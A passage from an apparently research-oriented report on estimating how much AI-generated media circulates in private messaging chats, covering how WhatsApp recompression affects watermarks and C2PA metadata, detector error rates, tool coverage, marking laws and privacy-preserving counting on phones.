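Some AI tools mark what they produce, which gives researchers firmer evidence than the judgments experts and classifiers make from how an item looks or sounds. A watermark is an imperceptible signal in the pixels, sound or wording that a matching detector can read. Provenance metadata is a record of origin stored in the file beside the media, such as the Content Credentials of C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Either kind of mark helps only if it is still readable when the item reaches a tipline or a donor's phone, and metadata rarely survives that long. Image watermarks usually survive ordinary compression, audio watermarks are less dependable, and short texts have too few words to carry a detectable mark.

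### What an app does to a photograph

When someone sends a photo on WhatsApp, their phone first makes a smaller copy by shrinking the picture if it is large and saving it as a JPEG. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step. Fine patterns usually get larger steps, so faint detail often rounds to zero. Videos go through a similar process, except that the phone stores most frames as changes from neighbouring frames.

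The phone then uploads the copy. According to *Forensic Analysis of WhatsApp Messenger on Android Smartphones* (2015), the server replies with an address from which the recipient's phone downloads the file, and investigators can match the two phones' copies by their SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint of the file. The server cannot recompress a file it cannot decrypt, so all compression must happen on the sender's phone.

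*Are Social Networks Watermarking Us or Are We (Unawarely) Watermarking Ourself?* (2020) compared images before and after sharing. WhatsApp, Telegram, Viber and WeChat changed every image file sent through them. When two profiles shared the same image, the resulting files were identical, so the compression evidently depended on the picture and not on the sender. *A Classification Engine for Image Ballistics of Social Data* (2016) also lists WhatsApp and Telegram among the platforms that always recompress images. WhatsApp has since added higher-quality settings, so current files may lose less detail.

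### Forwards and re-encodings

Indirect evidence suggests that forwarding within WhatsApp passes on the same file without compressing it again. *Networks in a World Unknown* (2020), a study of public WhatsApp groups during the Venezuelan refugee crisis, stored only a cryptographic hash of each image and used it to recognise reshared images, which works only if the copies are identical. More than 14,000 of the images that the 2019 Indian tipline received were exact copies of others. Some of these could be separate uploads of one original, since the compression gives the same result each time, but exact copies would be much rarer if every forward changed the file.

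The number of hops, meaning forwards from one chat to another, can differ from the number of re-encodings. WhatsApp's forwarding label doesn't show how often a file has been re-encoded, because saving the file and sending it afresh removes the label but makes the phone compress the file again. A file with the double arrow, which marks repeated forwarding, may have gone through WhatsApp's compression once, while an unlabelled copy may have gone through it four times.

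If a share s of watermarks survives each re-encoding, and each re-encoding is equally damaging, then

share still readable after k re-encodings = s^k

If 98% of provenance marks survive each re-encoding, about 90% survive five (0.98^5). Forwarding a file through 50 chats without re-encoding it would cause no further loss.

Later re-encodings may also do less damage than the first. Suppose a pattern in one block has a strength of 37 and the app rounds to multiples of 10. The first compression changes 37 to 40, and a second at the same setting leaves it at 40. The phone also doesn't need to shrink a picture that is already small enough. If the first re-encoding destroyed 2% of watermarks and the next four only 0.2% each, about 97% would survive. Moving between apps weakens this effect, because another app may round to multiples of 7, which turns 40 into 42. Cropping weakens it too, because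 the 8-by-8 blocks then start in different places and the rounding starts over.

| What the user does | Does the app or phone encode the picture again? | Metadata that was in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards it within WhatsApp | Apparently not | No further loss |
| Saves it and sends it as a new photo | Yes | Mostly removed |
| Sends the file as a document | No | Kept |
| Takes a screenshot and sends that | Yes, twice | Gone |
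| Shares it through another app | Usually | Usually removed |

The evidence for the row on documents is weak. Sammarco's *Which Apps Strip Photo Metadata?* reports that WhatsApp keeps all metadata when a user sends a photo as a document, removes most of it in the normal photo mode, and kept location data in about 23% of cases in its "best quality" mode. Sammarco was promoting a tool that removes metadata, and he focused on location and camera data, not records of AI generation. His result for documents is still plausible, because an app doesn't need to open a file to send it as a document.

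### Why metadata disappears

Metadata sits in the file's header, separate from the picture. A generator can add a line there stating that a model made the image, in a format from the IPTC, a news industry standards body. An app that makes a new JPEG loses this line unless it deliberately copies it, and most don't. *Robust Image Identification for Double-Compressed JPEG Images* (2018) notes that social networks delete most header metadata to protect privacy, since the header may also contain the place where a photo was taken. A screenshot has a new header, which is why Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* tells people to look for embedded information in the original file.

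C2PA has a further weakness in messaging apps. Its record, called a manifest, is digitally signed and normally contains a hash of the file's contents, so that moving it to a different picture can be detected. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, point out that any recompression or change of format invalidates this hash, even if the picture looks the same. So if WhatsApp copied the manifest unchanged into its smaller JPEG, a checker would report a mismatch. C2PA also allows "soft bindings", which connect a picture to its manifest through a watermark or a perceptual hash. These can survive recompression, but a similar picture may match the same manifest, either by accident or because someone made it to match.

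A valid manifest does not prove that a picture is genuine either. The same researchers signed AI-generated images with manifests that described only an edit in a photo program and left out the field that identifies AI-generated content. The standard permits this omission, and the signatures were valid.

Tiplines could ask users to send suspicious pictures as documents, which would preserve any remaining metadata. This would rarely help with pictures that arrived as WhatsApp photos, because the first sender's phone has already removed most of the metadata. In donated messages, the number of items with C2PA records would be close to zero whether AI-generated media was rare or common.

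### Writing a signal into the pixels

A watermark survives the loss of the header because it is part of the picture. A simple version writes one bit, a 0 or a 1, by adding a faint pattern to a set of N pixels. The software makes some pixels slightly lighter and others slightly darker, in an order that only the key reveals, and uses the reverse pattern for the other value. The detector adds up all the pixels, counting the ones that should be darker as negative. If the pattern changes each pixel by a, the mark adds a × N to this sum. The picture's own light and dark areas have nothing to do with the pattern, so they mostly cancel and leave a random remainder of about s × √N, where s is the typical variation between pixels. The strength of the signal is therefore

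strength = (a × N) ÷ (s × √N) = (a ÷ s) × √N

With 10,000 pixels for each bit, a change of one grey level and a variation of 20, the strength is 5, and the detector almost never misreads a bit. Halving the picture's width and height leaves 2,500 pixels for each bit, which lowers the strength to 2.5, and about 0.6% of bits are misread. If JPEG compression then removes half of the pattern, the strength falls to 1.25 and about 11% are misread. Cropping also removes pixels, so keeping a third of the picture leaves at most 58% of the strength, and the detector must also work out which part of the pattern remains.

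Current systems replace the fixed pattern with two neural networks, an encoder that adds the mark and a decoder that looks for it. Developers typically train them together, compressing or cropping the marked pictures before the decoder sees them, so that the encoder learns patterns the decoder can still recognise. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's version, which had marked over ten billion images and video frames. Its encoder works on finished pictures, so Google can use it with any generator, and its decoder can check a picture without the original.

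### Reading the mark

Suppose a tool hides a 48-bit code in each picture. In a picture without the mark, each bit that the decoder reads is like a coin toss and matches the code half the time. Requiring all 48 to match would miss many damaged marks, so the detector accepts a picture if at least 41 do. Out of 2^48 possible readings, or about 281 trillion, about 88 million match in 41 places or more, so

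chance that an unmarked picture passes = 88 million ÷ 281 trillion ≈ 3 in 10 million

The previous section's classifier wrongly flagged 294 of 9,800 genuine items. With this watermark, the expected number of false flags would be 0.003.

The same rule determines how much damage the mark can take.

| Bits misread | Chance that at least 41 of 48 still match |
|---|---|
| 5% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 20% | 23% |

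The chance of reading the mark falls slowly at first and then steeply as errors accumulate, so survival may not stay at the assumed 98% per re-encoding. If each re-encoding added new errors, the early ones would destroy hardly any marks, but a later one could destroy most of those left. If the damage mostly stopped after the first re-encoding, as with repeated rounding to the same step, later ones would destroy fewer marks than the first.

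The figure of 3 in 10 million also depends on the bits behaving like independent coin tosses, which may not be true of the decoder's output for a real photograph. *WARP* (2026), a benchmark of image watermarks, calculates detection rates both from this theoretical model and from 100,000 unmarked images. Even 100,000 images are too few to check such a low rate directly, because if the detector flagged none of them, the 95% upper limit on the false positive rate would still be about 3 in 100,000, or 100 times the theoretical rate.

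Deployed detectors have made mistakes that this arithmetic does not cover. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found five images shared by politicians that Google's tool described as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the tool. Some of those people might not have known that an editing program had used AI, but a researcher cannot assume that this explains every case.

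Chatbots that report a detector's result can add errors of their own. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) got inconsistent answers from Google's Gemini about whether one image carried the company's SynthID watermark. In *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) used Gemini to create a picture of two politicians with a McDonald's character. Gemini then told him the character had been added to a real photo, when the whole picture was synthetic. Researchers should use a detector that returns its own score and record the threshold.

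### Tests on images

In Google's own tests, Gowal and colleagues set each system's threshold to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images, then averaged the share of marked images it missed across a wide range of transformations. At that rate, about 10 of the 9,800 genuine items would be wrongly flagged. SynthID-O, the variant that Google offers to partners, missed fewer marked images than the other systems tested. However, an average over many edits does not predict the loss from WhatsApp's mixture of resizing and compression.

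In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, university researchers Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) tested Pixel Seal, an openly available watermark from Meta that hides 256 bits, on five images. After JPEG compression at quality 50, a rather harsh setting, the decoder still read 96.5% to 100% of the bits correctly. When they added random noise instead, it read only 61% to 74% correctly. They counted all five noisy images as detected because their threshold was 57.8%, which just under 1% of unmarked images would pass. A stricter threshold could miss some of the noisy images.

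| Share of 256 bits that must match | Unmarked images that would pass, in theory | Noisy images detected, of 5 | JPEG images detected, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57.8% | just under 1 in 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 65.6% | about 3 in 10 million | 3 | 5 |
| 75% | under 1 in a quadrillion | 0 | 5 |

A threshold that misidentifies 1% of unmarked images as marked would be a poor choice for measuring prevalence when only 2% of items are AI-generated. The threshold in the middle row is about as strict as requiring 41 of 48 bits to match. It can accept a lower share of matching bits because its code is longer, which makes a given share less likely to match by chance.

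The 2026 study by Nemecek and colleagues tested conditions closer to those of a messaging app. They made 500 images with the generator Stable Diffusion XL and marked them with Pixel Seal. To imitate a screenshot and a cycle of sharing on social media, they shrank each image to 75% of its size, compressed it at JPEG quality 70 and enlarged it again. Separately, they compressed the images at quality 80 and applied a 10% centre crop. Their procedure for comparing watermarks with metadata classified every image correctly in all of these conditions, which required at least 75% of the bits to be readable each time. With no losses among 500 images, the 95% upper limit on the loss rate for the simulated cycle is about 0.6%. They simulated only one cycle, on images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, while a picture in a chat may have started much larger or gone through several apps.

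Heavy cropping does far more damage. Reuters tested Meta's public detector on 40 images made with Muse Image, the company's image generator. In *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own*, Vyas and Davis (2026) report that the detector recognised all 40 originals but missed 55% of them after they were cropped to between a third and a half of their size. With so few images, the 95% interval for the share missed runs from about 40% to 69%. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal. People often crop pictures to fit a status update, cut out a logo or fill one corner of a collage, so researchers will encounter cropped images in real chats.

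Evidence from pictures in circulation is encouraging but anecdotal. In 2026 a hoax image of the US senator Mitch McConnell spread through screenshots on several platforms, and its SynthID watermark was still readable, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* (2026). Ars Technica made a more general claim in its headline, *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026). Such cases come to light because the mark was readable, while cases in which an unknown mark became unreadable go unreported. The EBU saw SynthID fail on a photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated image, and people sometimes share pictures this way. These results apply only to ordinary handling, because a determined person can often remove a watermark.

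Blurring a large portrait may also erase much of a watermark, so panels that blur faces should run the detector first.

### Video

A video gives a detector more evidence than a still image, because each frame can carry the mark. Google DeepMind (2024) marks every frame of the videos its generator produces, so a clip cut to a few seconds should still contain many marked frames. The company also says the mark survives crops, filters, frame-rate changes and lossy compression, but this is its own account of its product.

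In the 2025 test, Nemecek and colleagues marked five clips from the open generator CogVideoX-2b with Meta's Video Seal. The decoder read at least 98% of the bits in every clip after a speed change. After added noise, it recognised four of the five at the lenient threshold but only one at 75%. The team did not test compression on video, an important omission because messaging apps compress video heavily, and a frame stored mainly as changes from its neighbours may lose more of a faint pattern than a still photograph does.

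A video's frames and soundtrack also need separate checks. India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit often sees fakes that put a synthetic voice over ordinary footage. The frames of these videos have no AI watermark, so a detector that checks only frames will return a negative that is correct for the frames but misleading about the video. The EBU notes that OpenAI's detector accepts still images and audio files but not videos, so some journalists upload screenshots from videos, which contain no information about the voice.

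### Voice notes

Someone may share audio in a chat by forwarding the original file or by playing it aloud while recording a voice note. Re-recording adds the sound of the room and another round of compression with Opus, WhatsApp's format for voice notes. No published test appears to have measured whether speech watermarks survive Opus as WhatsApp uses it, so the closest evidence comes from tests of other kinds of processing.

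Google DeepMind describes its audio watermark as robust to noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed. In the 2025 test by Nemecek and colleagues, Meta's AudioSeal was tested on five clips from AudioGen, Meta's open sound generator. The detector found the watermark in all five originals, in none after a change of playback speed, and in one after added noise. AudioSeal is a different system, so this result does not contradict Google's description, but it shows that a watermark detectable in the original can become undetectable after a change that listeners would barely mind. Playing a voice note at higher speed, as many people do, does not alter the file.

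Lee, Jeong and Liu (2026), in *Tokens Change, Structure Endures*, studied the harsher process of repeatedly passing audio through neural codecs, which rebuild speech from codes called tokens. They note that most watermarks that a trained network adds to finished audio survive MP3 at 64 kilobits per second, but repeated neural codec passes at low bit rates remove most of them.

The researchers' own watermark, Redwing, is added while a speech model generates tokens. It uses a secret key to make certain tokens slightly more likely, and the detector converts the sound back into tokens and checks whether the favored ones are unusually common. Some tokens change every time software decodes and re-encodes the sound, so the researchers counted which tokens tend to replace one another in 20 hours of speech and gave similar values to those that often do. A typical substitution therefore barely affects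 the detector's score.

They then tested the watermark on answers that Moshi, a spoken dialogue model, gave to 600 questions. After eight passes through Moshi's own codec, the detector recognised 80.7% of the answers, compared with 8.3% for an ordinary token watermark. After eight passes through three other neural codecs, it recognised 77.5% to 93.0%. All of these results are at a false positive rate of about 1%. If 2% of recordings were AI-generated and all of those carried this watermark, a detector that recognised 80.7% of them would flag 161 of every 10,000 recordings correctly and 98 wrongly.

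Eight passes through a neural codec are much harsher than eight forwards in WhatsApp, which apparently involve no new encoding. The test is more relevant to recordings that people have passed through other voice software, and to future messaging apps if they adopt neural codecs. In this design, the detector's score grows roughly with the square root of the recording's length, so a 40-second voice note scores about twice as high as a 10-second one.

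### Why short messages carry too little signal

Copying or forwarding a text doesn't change its words, so a text watermark survives intact. But most chat messages are too short to hold one.

A language model writes one token at a time, each being a word or part of a word. In a common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves, one of them called green, and the software makes the model somewhat likelier to choose green tokens. The detector has the same key and counts them. Ordinary text has about half green tokens. If G of the T tokens are green, the score is

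z = (G − T ÷ 2) ÷ (√T ÷ 2)

which is the excess of green tokens measured in standard deviations. In a marked text of 100 tokens, or roughly 75 English words, 70 might be green, which gives a score of 20 ÷ 5 = 4. That is the threshold that Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, used for two watermarks of this kind. A message of 15 tokens could not reach it even if every token were green, because its score would be only 3.9. With the more realistic share of 70%, it would score about 1.5, and a threshold that low would also flag about 6% of messages that people had written themselves.

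Adding unmarked text also weakens the signal. If someone puts 100 tokens of their own before a 100-token marked text, the expected score falls from 4 to 2.8. Factual messages also carry less of the mark, because a model has little choice of wording when it states a fact or a name. Google DeepMind acknowledges this limitation in its own text watermark.

Tamim and Khan found high miss rates even on unaltered text. They generated 30 marked texts with each of three methods, and the detectors recognised nine, five and six of them. The third method was an open-source version of SynthID-Text, not the one Google runs, and its detector reported most of the texts it missed as uncertain. In a different setting, Liang and colleagues' WaterPark study, which Tamim and Khan cite, measured a much higher detection rate for SynthID on unaltered text, 99.8%, which fell to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing.

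Paraphrasing is probably rare when people forward a rumour word for word, but common when they translate it for relatives or shorten it. After Tamim and Khan had a language model rewrite the texts, the detectors missed every text they had initially detected from two of the methods and 58 of 59 rewritten versions from the third. The SynthID detector also flagged 10 of 184 (5.4%) rewritten texts that people had originally written.

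### Testing watermarks through WhatsApp itself

No published study appears to have sent watermarked media through WhatsApp and measured how many marks were still readable. Li and colleagues' procedure for testing classifiers on shared images would also work for watermarks, and researchers could do it with ordinary phones.

To test whether provenance marks survive, researchers could generate several hundred items with each tool that marks its output and check that the detector reads every original. They would then send the items in the ways people do, including as a normal photo, as a forward, as a saved copy sent afresh, as a screenshot, and through Telegram and back. Comparing hashes before and after a forward would also show whether WhatsApp passes on the same file. Because the sender's phone does the compressing, the test should include both iPhones and Android phones, including cheap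 models. Genuine photographs and recordings should go through the same steps to measure false alarms.

Researchers should test whole chains of re-encodings instead of extrapolating from one step. If 490 of 500 marks survived one re-encoding, the survival rate would be 98%, with a 95% interval of about 96% to 99%. Raising the ends of that interval to the fifth power gives a range of 83% to 95% after five re-encodings, and even that range assumes the survival rate is the same at each step. Sending the same 500 items through all five steps would measure survival directly, with a margin of error of about three percentage points.

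## From watermark detections to a prevalence estimate

Researchers can estimate the number of AI-generated items from a count of watermarked ones if they know what share of watermarks survives circulation and what share of AI-generated items carried a readable watermark from the start. The second share, called coverage, is harder to establish because it depends on which tools people use, and nobody has measured that for private chats.

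### Dividing by coverage and survival

Of N sampled items, N × prevalence are AI-generated. Multiplying by coverage gives the number that started with a watermark, and multiplying by the survival rate gives the number whose watermark a detector can still read. If the detector almost never flags an unmarked item, the detection rate is prevalence × coverage × survival rate, and therefore

prevalence = detection rate ÷ (coverage × survival rate)

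Suppose 60 of 10,000 items from a volunteer panel carry a watermark, a detection rate of 0.6%, and 90% of watermarks survive.

| Coverage | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7% |
| 30% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 1.3% |
| 70% | 1.0% |
| 100% | 0.7% |

A researcher who knows only that coverage lies between 30% and 70% can report a prevalence of about 1.0% to 2.2%. Sampling error widens this range to about 0.7% to 2.8%, even without clustering. A mistake about the survival rate matters less, because a true rate of 80% instead of 90% would raise every estimate in the table by an eighth.

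Coverage has to be measured in the same unit as prevalence, whether that is deliveries or items. If one deepfake from an unmarked tool goes viral, it greatly lowers the coverage of deliveries but barely lowers the coverage of items.

The formula does not account for false positives, which is reasonable only at a strict detection threshold. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that a watermark detector returns a p-value, the probability of seeing such content if it had no watermark, so whoever runs the detector can choose the false positive rate. At the 0.1% rate Google used when comparing watermarks, about 10 of the 60 detections would be false. Subtracting them lowers the estimate at 50% coverage from 1.3% to 1.1%.

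Coverage and survival cannot exceed 100%, so the detection rate is a floor. At least 0.6% of the sampled items are AI-generated, whatever tools people used. This floor applies only to the sample, not to all chats. It also assumes that a model made each marked item or changed what it shows, which is not always true. OpenAI says a detection means that its tools generated or exported the file. Meta's *Video Invisible Watermarking at Scale* (2025) includes verifying who first posted a video among the uses of its marks. If 15 of the 60 detected items were genuine photographs with a trivial AI edit, the floor would be 0.45%.

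### Which tools mark their output

Google had watermarked over 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio by May 2026, according to the trade news site PPC Land. The total a year earlier was about 10 billion items. Coverage cannot be calculated from these figures, because nobody knows how many images other companies' tools made or how many of Google's were sent in a chat. Google also leaves some output unmarked, such as nearly uniform images and flat-coloured logos, where the watermark would be visible. A greeting in plain lettering on a plain background might well go unmarked.

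OpenAI began adding Google's SynthID watermark to its images in spring 2026 and now marks audio too. *Dream machine* (2026) lists the voice company ElevenLabs and the South Korean company Kakao as other adopters, and PPC Land adds Nvidia. Meta puts its own watermark, Content Seal, in every picture from its Muse Image generator, according to a Reuters report carried by GDN Online. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, puts invisible watermarks in material from its apps, including the video editor CapCut.

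Each company's public detector recognises only that company's output. Google's Gemini chatbot cannot recognise OpenAI's images, even though OpenAI also uses SynthID. Coverage therefore depends on which detectors a researcher can run. Suppose Google's tools made 30% of the AI-generated items in some chats, OpenAI's 25%, Meta's 15% and unmarked tools the other 30%. If the three companies mark all their output, coverage is 70% for a researcher with all three detectors and 30% for one with only Google's.

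Smaller tools mark their output much less often. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators and found machine-readable marks in the output of 19. Eight of those 19 used an invisible watermark, and five of the eight marked only some images. Most of the other 11 relied on metadata, which rarely survives a messaging app.

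The researchers found no marks in images from five of the most downloaded open-weight models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Anyone can download and run these models. Some developers of such models supply watermarking software, but many apps built on their models produced unmarked images. The survey's figures are shares of tools, and one popular generator may make more images than the other 49 combined. The survey also predates OpenAI's adoption of SynthID.

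### Images from X as evidence of coverage

Ali also ran OpenAI's detector on 200 of the GPT-Image-2 images from X that he had used to test classifiers. It found SynthID in 36, or 18%.

| Date of post, 2026 | Images | With SynthID |
|---|---|---|
| 21 to 24 April | 145 | 0 |
| 25 to 28 April | 55 | 36 (65%) |

OpenAI released the model on 21 April and apparently began marking its images about four days later, although it did not announce this until 19 May. Of the 164 images without a readable mark, 145 date from before marking began. Some of these would have lacked a readable mark anyway, but at the later rate of 65%, about 95 would have had one. The rollout date therefore explains at least 95 (58%) of the 164 missing marks, and possibly as many as 145 (88%).

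The way the images were collected probably explains why some of the 19 later images have no mark. Zewde, Ren and colleagues (2026) collected the images for *GPT-Image-2 in the Wild* using the wording of posts and X's "Made with AI" badge, so some may come from other generators. Hive's classifier attributed at least 26 of the 168 images it flagged to other companies' models, though it may have been wrong about some. People may also have posted images on or after 25 April that they had made earlier. X had also resized about three-quarters of the collection, which could have damaged some marks.

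The 65% figure (95% interval about 52% to 77%) therefore combines coverage, survival and errors in the collection. It describes one company's images a few days after the company began marking them. It does not measure the share of all AI-generated images that carry a watermark.

OpenAI's detector flagged none of Ali's 200 genuine photographs, but, as with Hive's classifier, its false positive rate could still be as high as three times the detection rate in the example. Researchers would need about 5,000 genuine items with no false flags to show that the false positive rate is below 0.06%, a tenth of the detection rate.

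### Measuring coverage in the chats themselves

Researchers could instead estimate coverage from their own sample. They would first identify some AI-generated items without using watermarks, by tracing their origins or asking experts, then count how many carry a watermark. If 22 of 40 items do, coverage × survival is 55%, and a detection rate of 0.6% gives a prevalence of 1.1%. They would not need a separate survival rate, because the 40 items have already circulated.

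With only 40 items, the 95% interval for the 55% coverage estimate runs from 40% to 69%, which gives a prevalence between 0.9% and 1.5%. The method also assumes that experts recognize marked and unmarked AI-generated items equally well. If the large companies' generators make the most convincing pictures, experts will miss more of the marked items, and the coverage estimates will be too low.

### Deceptive items and changes over time

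Coverage is probably lower among deceptive items, because people who want to deceive can choose tools that leave no mark. Some of the large companies' generators that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested refused a request for a fake photograph of Donald Trump, which may push these users towards open-weight models. Others may try to remove the mark. PPC Land describes a project from March 2026 in which Alosh Denny analysed about 123,000 Gemini images, found a regular pattern in the watermark and built a tool to weaken it. The same pattern could help someone add a false mark to a genuine photograph to discredit it. These results are Denny's own, and nobody appears to have replicated them.

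Applying the general coverage rate to deceptive material can produce a large error. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 misleading items are AI-generated, but only 15% of them started with a watermark, compared with 60% of AI-generated items in general. If 90% of those watermarks survive, the detector would find 27 items. Dividing 2.7% by 0.6 × 0.9 gives a prevalence of 5%, when the true figure is 20%.

Changes in coverage can also look like changes in prevalence. If prevalence stays at 2% and survival at 90% while coverage rises from 30% to 70%, the detection rate rises from 0.54% to 1.26%. A researcher who still assumed 30% coverage would report a prevalence of 4.7%. OpenAI's rollout could have caused such a jump, and companies complying with new laws could cause others. Tracking a single company's mark avoids the effect of other companies' rollouts, but the result will still change if that company's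 tools become more or less popular. Estimating coverage again at each measurement is safer.

### Who can run the detectors

The public detectors are designed for checking a few files, according to the companies' own pages and EBU Spotlight (2026).

| Company | Files accepted | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Google, through Gemini | Images, videos under 90 seconds, audio | About 10 of each per day |
| OpenAI | Images, audio, PDFs | One file at a time on the website |
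| Meta | Images, video, audio | Videos up to 50 MB |
| TikTok | Images, video | Images up to 20 MB, videos up to 100 MB |

At Gemini's limit, checking 10,000 images would take one account about 1,000 days. Google also has a portal with a waiting list for journalists and researchers, and it has previewed a bulk service with selected companies. OpenAI now offers an API and accepts applications for higher limits, so it is the most practical option for a large sample. Before this was available, Ali needed about four days to check 400 images.

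Google does not let outsiders run its image detector on their own computers, so each check requires sending the file to Google. For messages from private chats, the donor's consent would have to cover this upload, and the message's original sender will usually not know about it.

Indicator, a publication about digital deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 large providers in August 2026. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven had no dedicated public detector, and that only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every image from the company's own generator.

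Gemini has also given wrong answers. In January 2026 it gave The Intercept inconsistent answers about a picture the White House had posted of an activist crying during her arrest. Gemini first answered that Google's AI had altered the picture, then that it was an authentic photograph, and finally that it was not made with Google's AI.

In July, *Warning* (Schenk, 2026) showed that Gemini repeated its result for the first file in a chat when asked about a later one. Google fixed the fault by 16 July. A researcher who had uploaded random items in chats of ten would still have got the right detection rate on average, but each chat would have given one result ten times. The sample would therefore have held only a tenth as much information, which is a design effect of 10 by the earlier formula.

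### Laws that require marking

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to ensure that outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The rule has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, while systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (EU, *Safer and more transparent AI*).

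The law should raise coverage, but not to 100%. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that the law covers systems, such as apps and websites, but not the models behind them. The provider of an app built on a model must mark the output, but a company that only publishes the model for download has no such duty, and neither does a person who runs it at home.

The European Commission announced a voluntary code on how to comply with rules for marking and labelling AI-generated content (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). PPC Land reports that the code requires at least two layers of marking for images, audio and video. It also requires a watermark for free-form text longer than 200 tokens, a threshold that excludes most chat messages. Indicator counted 82 signatories to the code's section for providers.

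The law firm PLMJ notes that the code expects interoperable watermarking solutions by 2 February 2027. If one check could then read every signatory's marks, a researcher who had been using only Google's detector would see coverage in the earlier example rise from 30% to 70%. Her detection rate would more than double even if the chats had not changed. She could avoid reporting a false trend by keeping the old items, with donors' consent, and rechecking them with the new detector.

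A California law that also took effect on 2 August requires providers with more than a million monthly users to offer a free detector, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026) lists India, where researchers have collected most of the evidence on private chats, among the places with new rules on AI labels. Such rules help with measurement only if they lead companies to embed a durable mark in the media, since a visible label can be cropped out.

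### Labels on platforms

The same Indicator article reports an audit of how social media platforms label AI content. Its reporter made more than 200 images and videos with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the posts, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105. In the previous audit, in October 2025, the same platforms labelled 169 of 516 posts.

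The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), whose metadata standard Meta uses, traced many of the failures to incompatible formats. According to IPTC (2026), LinkedIn apparently read C2PA records but not IPTC tags, while Instagram did the reverse. Pinterest read both, but not the more complex version of C2PA that Google used. Counting only labelled posts on Instagram would have found about one in seven of the AI-generated images in the audit, although all three companies say they mark their output.

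WhatsApp is developing a label for AI-generated posts in channels, its public broadcast feeds. In a test version from August 2026, administrators would add the label to pictures and videos by hand, whichever tool had made them, according to Agarwal's *WhatsApp is making it easier for channel admins to label AI-generated posts*. The share of labelled posts would therefore depend on administrators' honesty as well as on how much AI-generated media they post. It would be a poor guide to deceptive media, and private chats would not have the label.

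## Counting on users' phones without collecting messages

Someone has to upload a private picture to check it with Google's watermark detector, and volunteer panels ask people to donate whole conversations. A recipient's phone could do the checking instead, because it already holds every message in readable form. Software on the phone would examine each picture, video or voice note and send out only a count, either with random noise added or encrypted so that researchers can read only the total for many phones. People who would never donate their chats might agree to this. However, nobody could look at the items afterwards to check whether the software labelled them correctly.

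### Randomised response

The statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in 1965 for survey questions that people would rather not answer truthfully. Here the question would be whether a phone received any AI-generated media this month. The phone works out the true answer and reports it with probability

p = e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε)

and otherwise reports the opposite. The number ε (epsilon) sets the level of privacy, and smaller values give more. With ε = 1, p is about 73%, so a single "yes" proves little. In the imaginary network, where 35% of users received AI-generated media, seeing a user's "yes" raises the chance that she is one of them from 35% to 59%.

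The analyst can still recover the overall share. If π is the share of users exposed and A the share of phones that report yes, then A = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p), and therefore

π = (A + p − 1) ÷ (2p − 1)

The researcher can estimate the true share with the Rogan-Gladen correction, treating the phones' reports as results from a test with 73% sensitivity and 73% specificity. She knows both rates exactly because she chose them. In the network, 43.1% of phones would report yes, and (0.431 − 0.269) ÷ 0.462 recovers the true share of 35%.

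Dividing by 0.462 also enlarges the sampling error. With 10,000 phones, the 95% margin of error is 2.1 percentage points, about the same as for 2,000 phones without noise. That is precise enough to estimate a share of 35%, but not a share near 1%, such as the share of users who received one particular deepfake. At 1%, 100 of the 10,000 phones would have received it, while about 2,660 of the others would report yes by chance.

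| ε | Chance of reporting the truth | Margin if the true share is 35% | Margin if the true share is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.1 points | 1.9 points |
| 2 | 88% | 1.3 points | 0.9 points |
| 3 | 95% | 1.0 points | 0.5 points |
| No noise | 100% | 0.9 points | 0.2 points |

Keeping ε at 1 and cutting the margin of error for the 1% share to 0.4 percentage points would take about 230,000 phones. Raising ε to 3 would take fewer phones, but a "yes" would then multiply the odds that the user received the deepfake by 20 instead of 2.7.

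The share of media deliveries that are AI-generated is almost as hard to estimate. Each phone could pick one of its media deliveries at random and report, with the same noise, whether it was AI-generated. If the network's true share were 2%, an estimate from 10,000 phones would have a margin of error of 1.9 percentage points. It would also count every user equally, although some receive far more media than others.

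Repeated reports weaken privacy. If a phone adds fresh noise every week at ε = 1, it will report "yes" about 38 times a year for a user who is always exposed and about 14 times for a user who never is, so anyone with the full record could easily tell them apart. The phone can avoid this by repeating its first noisy answer for as long as the true answer stays the same.

None of this corrects mistakes by the phone's own detector. Users in the network receive 100 media deliveries a month on average. At the 97% specificity of the earlier classifier example, the phones of about 95% of users who received nothing AI-generated would still report "yes" because the detector flagged at least one genuine item. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce a wrong answer for about 10% of these users. A yes-or-no question about a whole month therefore needs something like a watermark detector with a very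 strict threshold.

### Adding up encrypted answers

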